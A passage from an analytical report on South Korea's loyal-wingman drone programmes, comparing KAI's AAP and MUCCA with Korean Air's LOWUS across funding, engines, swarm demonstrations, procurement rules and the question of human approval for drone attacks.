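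### Human approval of attacks

A lost link also raises the question of who decides to attack. A SUCA with a warhead might find a missile launcher just after the enemy has jammed the drone's link. If a person has to approve every attack, the drone must let the launcher go, and the jamming has protected it. If the drone may attack by itself, it could destroy a lorry that it has mistaken for a launcher.

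KAI and the air force have said little in public that would settle whether a human must approve the release of weapons. In the Asia Business Daily's account of a future mission, the human pilot decides where to go, what to prioritise and when to abort, but the account does not mention permission to fire. Bizhankook expects unmanned systems to carry out major combat operations "without direct human intervention", but those are the journalist's words. KAI's goal of full autonomy by 2035 is compatible with either rule, since a drone could fly an entire mission by itself and still need human approval to release a weapon.

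KAI has discussed safeguards in more general terms. At a seminar during ADEX 2025, KAI research head Lee Chang-han said the company was preparing a framework for responsible AI that would prioritise ethics and trust. Lee also proposed a certification system for defence AI and South Korean guidelines in line with NATO and UN standards, according to Kim (2025), in *[ADEX 2025 Field] Korean Society of Defense Technology Holds 4th TNT Seminar*. Certification would establish whether the software is reliable enough to use, not who authorises a particular attack. Software that keeps learning would also be difficult to certify, because the version that passed might soon be out of date.

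At the seminar, Colonel Jang Jae-man, who heads the air force's AI centre, called for more flight demonstrations and for common architectures and protocols. 한 reports that Kim Song-hyun, a professor at the Air Force Academy, argued a year later that cadets should learn from experience how an AI partner makes judgements and how far they can trust it with a mission. None of the speakers said whether a person must approve each weapon release, though the military may have a rule on this.

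Well before it arms a drone, KAI will need to know whether a person must approve each attack, because that rule affects the design. The person would need a picture clear enough to judge the target, and a data link that can deliver it in the few minutes before a mobile launcher drives away.

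## Who pays, and the competition with Korean Air, 2021 to 2026

KAI has funded most of its drone work itself, hoping that the government will later pay for a full development programme. Korean Air started with government money. Its aerospace division is working with the state to build a stealthy loyal wingman called LOWUS (Low Observable Wingman UAV System). By late 2026 KAI was flying a small drone and had only models of a large one, while Korean Air had built a large drone and had only designs and a mock-up for small ones.

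### KAI's own money

In February 2024 KAI announced that it would invest 102.5 billion won (about $77 million) in technology for unmanned fighters. *KAI to invest $76 mn in unmanned fighter jets* (Hyung-Kyu Kim, 2024) reports that the money covers concept studies, demonstrations of autonomous flight, control technology for the AI pilot and high-performance data links. The investment equals about 41 percent of KAI's operating profit for 2023, although KAI will presumably spread it over several years.

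Bizhankook reports a plan, apparently also from 2024, to invest 150 billion won in AI, big data and autonomous systems. Both this plan and the earlier one fund AI and autonomy, so they probably overlap, but KAI has not explained how. The total could be anywhere from 150 billion won, if the new plan includes all of the earlier sum, to 252.5 billion won, if the two are separate.

KAI also paid 6 billion won ($4.1 million) for 9.87 percent of GenGenAI, the company that supplies synthetic training data for K-AILOT. That made KAI the second-largest shareholder and valued the company at about 61 billion won. According to FlightGlobal, KAI expects GenGenAI to cut the time spent collecting data by up to 90 percent and the cost by more than half. The purchase fits the aims of the 150 billion won plan, but KAI may have counted it separately.

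None of these sums is a budget for the AAP alone. The flight demonstrations in the 2024 plan probably include the AAP's, but KAI has not published their share of the money. It does not seem to have published a unit price for the AAP either, so outsiders cannot check whether the drone is cheap enough to lose. The 16.16 billion won mentioned in a 2023 Shephard Media caption is for another KAI aircraft, the MPUV.

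In June 2026 NH Nonghyup Bank agreed to provide KAI with about 1 trillion won of finance over three years for technology, factories and expansion abroad, as Moon (문, 2026) reports in *NH농협은행-KAI, 1조원 규모 금융협력 체결···K-방산·우주산업 지원*. KAI can use this credit across its whole business, including fighters, helicopters and satellites.

### The request for state support

Kang Goo-young, KAI's president at the time of the 150 billion won plan, told Bizhankook that the company would struggle to develop such combat systems without government support because they cost so much. He suggested that in return KAI could provide aircraft for verifying the AI that many universities, research institutes and defence companies were developing but had nowhere to verify.

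Kang had an obvious interest in saying this, but KAI's progress since then supports him. KAI was able to build and fly a 150 kg drone with its own money. It has so far shown MUCCA only as a model, and that aircraft would weigh 36 times as much and need a stealthy airframe, a much larger engine and weapons trials.

KAI does not appear to have won a state contract to develop either aircraft. The closest thing to one is the industry ministry's AI chip project, which could pay for some drone flights but is meant to develop a chip and a control system.

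### LOWUS, the state-funded wingman

ADD, the military research agency, began the LOWUS project in November 2021 and selected Korean Air in August 2022. According to Janes, ADD had by then completed the basic design, and the two organisations were to work out the details together. Korean Air also took on the system that would link one crewed aircraft to three or four of the drones. TWZ reports that DAPA pays for the work. The money comes from a DAPA programme for future defence technology, which Rajkumar (2025) describes in *Korean Air unveils low observable wingman UAV system technology demonstrator*. Korean Air therefore joined after the state had paid for the earliest and most uncertain stage of the design, whereas KAI has had to finance that stage of MUCCA itself.

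ADD and Korean Air rolled out the first LOWUS in Busan on 25 February 2025. The aircraft is 10.4 m long, has a wingspan of 9.4 m and weighs up to 5,700 kg at take-off, according to *KAL-ASD reveals new CCA amid plans to flight-test LOWUS loyal wingman* (Kadidal, 2025). Its payload is 400 to 500 kg. MUCCA would weigh 5 percent less and carry up to 545 kg, so the two aircraft are close enough in size to compete for the same job.

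The first flight has slipped. At the roll-out, ADD expected it before the end of 2025 (Kadidal 2025, *South Korea unveils 'loyal wingman' tech demonstrator*). At the ADEX show that October, Minseok Kim (2025) still gave December as the date in *Korean Air Prepares To Fly South Korea's First CCA*, but Kilho Lee of Korean Air told FlightGlobal that the aircraft would fly in 2026. ADD already had the first LOWUS and was testing it on the ground. Korean Air also expected one aircraft to begin flights in about April 2026 to measure how strongly it reflects radar.

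LOWUS had probably not flown by early December 2026, since neither ADD nor Korean Air appears to have announced a flight. Korean Air had a good opportunity to announce one in September, when it described its drone work to about 300 people from the armed forces, universities and industry. *대한항공, '무인기 기술교류회' 개최* (Seo (서), 2026) mentions presentations there on a fast multipurpose drone and an AI pilot, but not a LOWUS flight. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence, because ADD could have flown a stealthy military prototype without telling the public.

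The delay matters because ADD wants a pilot in another aircraft to control LOWUS in flight in 2027. Engineers must first establish that the drone takes off, handles and lands safely, which usually takes many flights. The crewed aircraft will be KAI's KT-1, a propeller-driven trainer much slower than a KF-21, so the test will not show that LOWUS and a crewed aircraft can work together at fighter speeds. The test would still go further than KAI's formation flight of November 2026, in which the FA-50's crew probably did not direct the AAP.

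The LOWUS now in testing, called Block 1, is a technology demonstrator that the air force does not intend to buy. Lee told FlightGlobal that any purchase would be of Block 2, a somewhat larger aircraft that carries its weapons internally. Development would start in 2028, drawing on experience with Block 1, and could take four years. Korean Air thinks Block 2 could enter service in 2032 alongside a later version of the KF-21, but the government has not set a date.

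Lee also said that a LOWUS would cost at most 20 percent of the price of a crewed fighter. At that limit, four would cost 80 percent as much as the fighter they accompany. The air force would have to decide whether four drones are more useful than putting the same money toward another fighter, and commanders might hesitate to risk such expensive aircraft as decoys. Korean Air therefore has the same reason as KAI to want a cheaper drone to fly in front.

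### A Korean engine for LOWUS

The LOWUS prototypes use Ukrainian engines with 5,500 lb of thrust. FlightGlobal calls them turbojets, while GBP lists a turbofan, which usually burns less fuel. The planned South Korean replacement is a turbofan with the same thrust.

Hanwha Aerospace is developing the replacement with ADD. On 7 July 2026 they presented the first prototype at Changwon as ground tests began. South Korean companies already make missile engines, but those only have to work once. The new engine is the country's first prototype designed to last thousands of hours, according to Choi Ran (최란, 2026) in *한화에어로-국과연, '장수명 무인기 엔진' 국산화...처음 공개*. Kadidal also reports the unveiling in *South Korea unveils new UAV engines*.

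The main reason to replace a working engine is control over exports. The country that makes an engine can usually veto the sale of an aircraft that uses it. Choi notes that South Korea cannot export the KF-21 or FA-50 without American consent. Ukraine could also have trouble delivering engines, because its factories are within range of Russian missiles.

Kim Jong-ho, who manages Hanwha's advanced engine projects, said the drone could not really succeed unless the engine did. He expects to flight-test the engine on the drone in the early 2030s. That leaves little or no time before 2032, when Korean Air hopes the drone will enter service, so the first operational LOWUS may need Ukrainian engines or be late.

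KAI would face the same choice with MUCCA. A foreign engine would be available sooner but could restrict exports. A South Korean one would probably come from Hanwha, which describes itself as the only company in the country able to design, build and test aircraft engines.

### Korean Air's small drones

Korean Air has designed small drones for the same role as the AAP. In 2024 it showed the KUS-RP, which is 3 m long, weighs up to 200 kg and would keep its wings folded until another aircraft released it. Its top speed is Mach 0.9, compared with Mach 0.6 for the AAP-150, so it could keep up with a fighter cruising below the speed of sound. The AAP-150 would struggle to do so.

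Korean Air asked the government to support a test launch of the KUS-RP from a larger drone, but had not received approval when Aviation Week reported on it in 2024. The government's support for LOWUS evidently did not extend automatically to the company's other drones.

Korean Air then showed a full-scale mock-up of the KUS-FX at ADEX in October 2025, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Korean Air unveils UAVs at ADEX 2025* (2025). The KUS-FX is an expendable drone for reconnaissance, electronic warfare, finding targets and acting as a decoy, and would fly with either LOWUS or a crewed fighter. Korean Air had completed only the concept design, and was discussing the launcher with Anduril, an American defence company that is also helping Korean Air with autonomy. Korean Air hoped to give the air force a demonstration between July and September 2026, but does not appear to have announced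 one.

Korean Air did demonstrate a swarm of other drones in that period, flying 22 together on 16 September 2026 during a defence ministry event at an army training ground in Pocheon. Two drones went ahead and used AI to identify targets. Ten more manoeuvred as a group to confuse the imagined air defences, and the last ten dived vertically onto the targets. Seo (서, 2026) reports in *대한항공, 독자 개발 'AI 드론' 군집비행·군집타격 시연 성료* that, according to Korean Air, none collided and all completed their missions.

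KAI still has to demonstrate this kind of teamwork with K-AILOT, and the sequence closely resembles the raid in KAI's Singapore slides. But Korean Air did not report any jamming or real air defences, and the drones were presumably much slower than jets, which gives software more time to prevent a collision. Korean Air will have to show that its swarm software works on something like the KUS-FX. KAI has a suitable jet but has not yet flown a swarm of them.

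Korean Air could also take some of the AAP's strike work with a cheaper aircraft. It is developing a 160 kg loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. FlightGlobal gives it a range of 810 nautical miles (1,500 km) and a flight time of 12 hours, which implies an average speed of about 125 km/h. That is too slow to accompany a fighter, but the drone could hunt for missile launchers for far longer than a small jet could.

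| Company and aircraft | Take-off weight | Engine | Main funding | State of testing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAI MUCCA (large) | 5,420 kg | Turbojet, 4,100 lb thrust | KAI | Display model |
| Korean Air LOWUS (large) | 5,700 kg | Ukrainian jet, 5,500 lb thrust | State, through DAPA and ADD | Prototypes built, no announced flight |
| KAI AAP-150 (small) | 150 kg | Turbojet, thrust not given | KAI | Flying, including one formation flight with an FA-50 |
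| KAI SUCA, or AAP-220 (small) | 220 kg | Not given | KAI | Display model |
| Korean Air KUS-RP (small) | 200 kg | Turbojet, 337 lb thrust | No known state contract | Design, no announced flight |
| Korean Air KUS-FX (small) | Not given | Not given | No known state contract | Full-scale mock-up, no announced flight |

LOWUS has about 0.44 lb of thrust for each pound of take-off weight, compared with 0.34 for MUCCA, so it should climb and accelerate better if the two have similar drag. MUCCA's smaller engine may make it cheaper, which would help KAI if the air force cares more about the number of aircraft than their performance.

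### A state-backed loan for Korean Air

On 26 November 2026 the state-backed National Growth Fund approved a 1.1 trillion won loan for Korean Air's work on drones and future air mobility. The company plans to build a research centre in Bucheon and enlarge its drone plant in Busan, according to Do (도, 2026) in *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*. Aviation Week's *South Korea Backs Korean Air's Uncrewed Aircraft Expansion Plans* (2026) puts the loan at $830 million.

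The government had regional as well as military reasons for helping. In July the head of the financial regulator had pointed out that none of the fund's 21 approved projects belonged to a Busan company. Lim Woo-seop (임우섭, 2026), in *금융위, 부산 지역 '미래 모빌리티·방산' 첨단기업 지원*, reports that the regulator's plan to address this included Korean Air's drone expansion. The loan is therefore poor evidence that the air force has chosen LOWUS.

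It is also only slightly larger than the financing that NH Nonghyup Bank offered KAI, and Korean Air has to pay it back. A more lasting advantage is that Korean Air already builds large drones for the air force. In December 2023 it won a contract for 12 propeller-driven reconnaissance drones, and in October 2025 it was discussing eight more. Even so, Lee told FlightGlobal that funding problems had led the company to pause its own KUS-FC design, a tailless combat drone with a 20 m wingspan. Korean Air's experience with that aircraft supports Kang's argument as well as KAI's experience does.

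### What the air force has decided

Both companies are designing drones for an air force requirement that Aviation Week dates to 2030. Hyung-Kyu Kim reported that the government intended to launch the development project by then, with KAI hoping to lead it. This suggests that 2030 is the date for starting development rather than entering service. Korean Air expects to need four years to develop Block 2 even after building a demonstrator, so a project that began in 2030 would probably not deliver aircraft until about 2034, still well before the air force's target of 2040.

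The defence ministry's plan of 15 May 2026 for a sixth-generation KF-21 made the long-term demand for such drones clearer, but the ministry could buy them from either KAI or Korean Air. KAI is also working to make the fighter harder to detect on radar, according to Janes (2026).

KAI will be involved whichever drone wins, because it builds the fighter. It is the obvious choice for the required work of fitting the data link, changing the cockpit displays and proving that the crew can give orders safely. It could use this position to argue that one company should design both the fighter and the drone. The air force could reasonably answer that a second supplier would give it more bargaining power.

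The air force had not announced a winner by early December 2026. As Oh reported, it intends to buy foreign drones for its American-made jets, and an air force officer said in November 2026 that foreign technology was now under consideration. A foreign drone could arrive sooner, especially for the F-35A, whose American manufacturer controls most changes to it. But each foreign purchase would leave fewer orders for KAI and Korean Air, and small orders make each drone more expensive.

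The officer also argued that rules which fix a weapon's performance in advance do not suit AI. Under such rules, the military sets performance figures and the supplier must meet them in tests. This works well for a wing or an engine. But suppose the air force specified in 2028 that a drone must recognise 20 types of vehicle, and received it in 2032. By then the software might recognise 200, or the enemy might have a new launcher not among the 20. The supplier could pass the test with an outdated drone, and might have no contract to improve it.

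A more flexible contract would let the air force buy an early version and pay for regular updates. That would suit both KAI, which has been flying K-AILOT since 2025, and Korean Air, which is developing its own AI pilot. Without fixed targets, however, the air force would find it harder to reject software that does not work. It would still need firm limits on matters such as collisions and false targets, even if it left other goals open.

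### Hanwha's position on both sides

Hanwha supplies the KF-21's radar, is developing the engine for LOWUS and owns 15.89 percent of KAI, a stake that South Korea's competition regulator approved on 31 August 2026. Hanwha Aerospace, the engine maker, holds 9.90 percent directly and another 1.01 percent through its American subsidiary, while Hanwha Systems holds 4.98 percent, according to Choi Ran (최란, 2026), in *한화, KAI 지분 15.89% 확보⋯공정위 주식 취득 승인*.

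The regulator found that this did not give Hanwha control of KAI. The Export-Import Bank and the National Pension Service together hold 35.16 percent, more than twice Hanwha's stake. Hanwha would need another review if it became the largest shareholder, filled a third of KAI's executive posts with its own executives or shared a chief executive with KAI. It would have to buy more than 10 percent of the company to overtake the Export-Import Bank, unless the bank sold some of its shares. The Korea Times' *Hanwha expands KAI stake, deepening aerospace ambitions* (2026) identifies KAI's privatisation as the largest remaining obstacle. Lee Seung-yong (이승용, 2026) writes in *한화, 삼성·두산·대우 인수로 키운 방산사업···KAI로 영토 넓힌다* that the two companies are more likely to cooperate on joint development for now.

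Hanwha's asset management company also took part in a $240 million funding round for Shield AI, FlightGlobal reports. KAI uses the American company's software to check its AI pilot. Hanwha can sell the engines if the air force chooses LOWUS, but it will also benefit as a KAI shareholder if the air force chooses MUCCA, and could supply that engine too.
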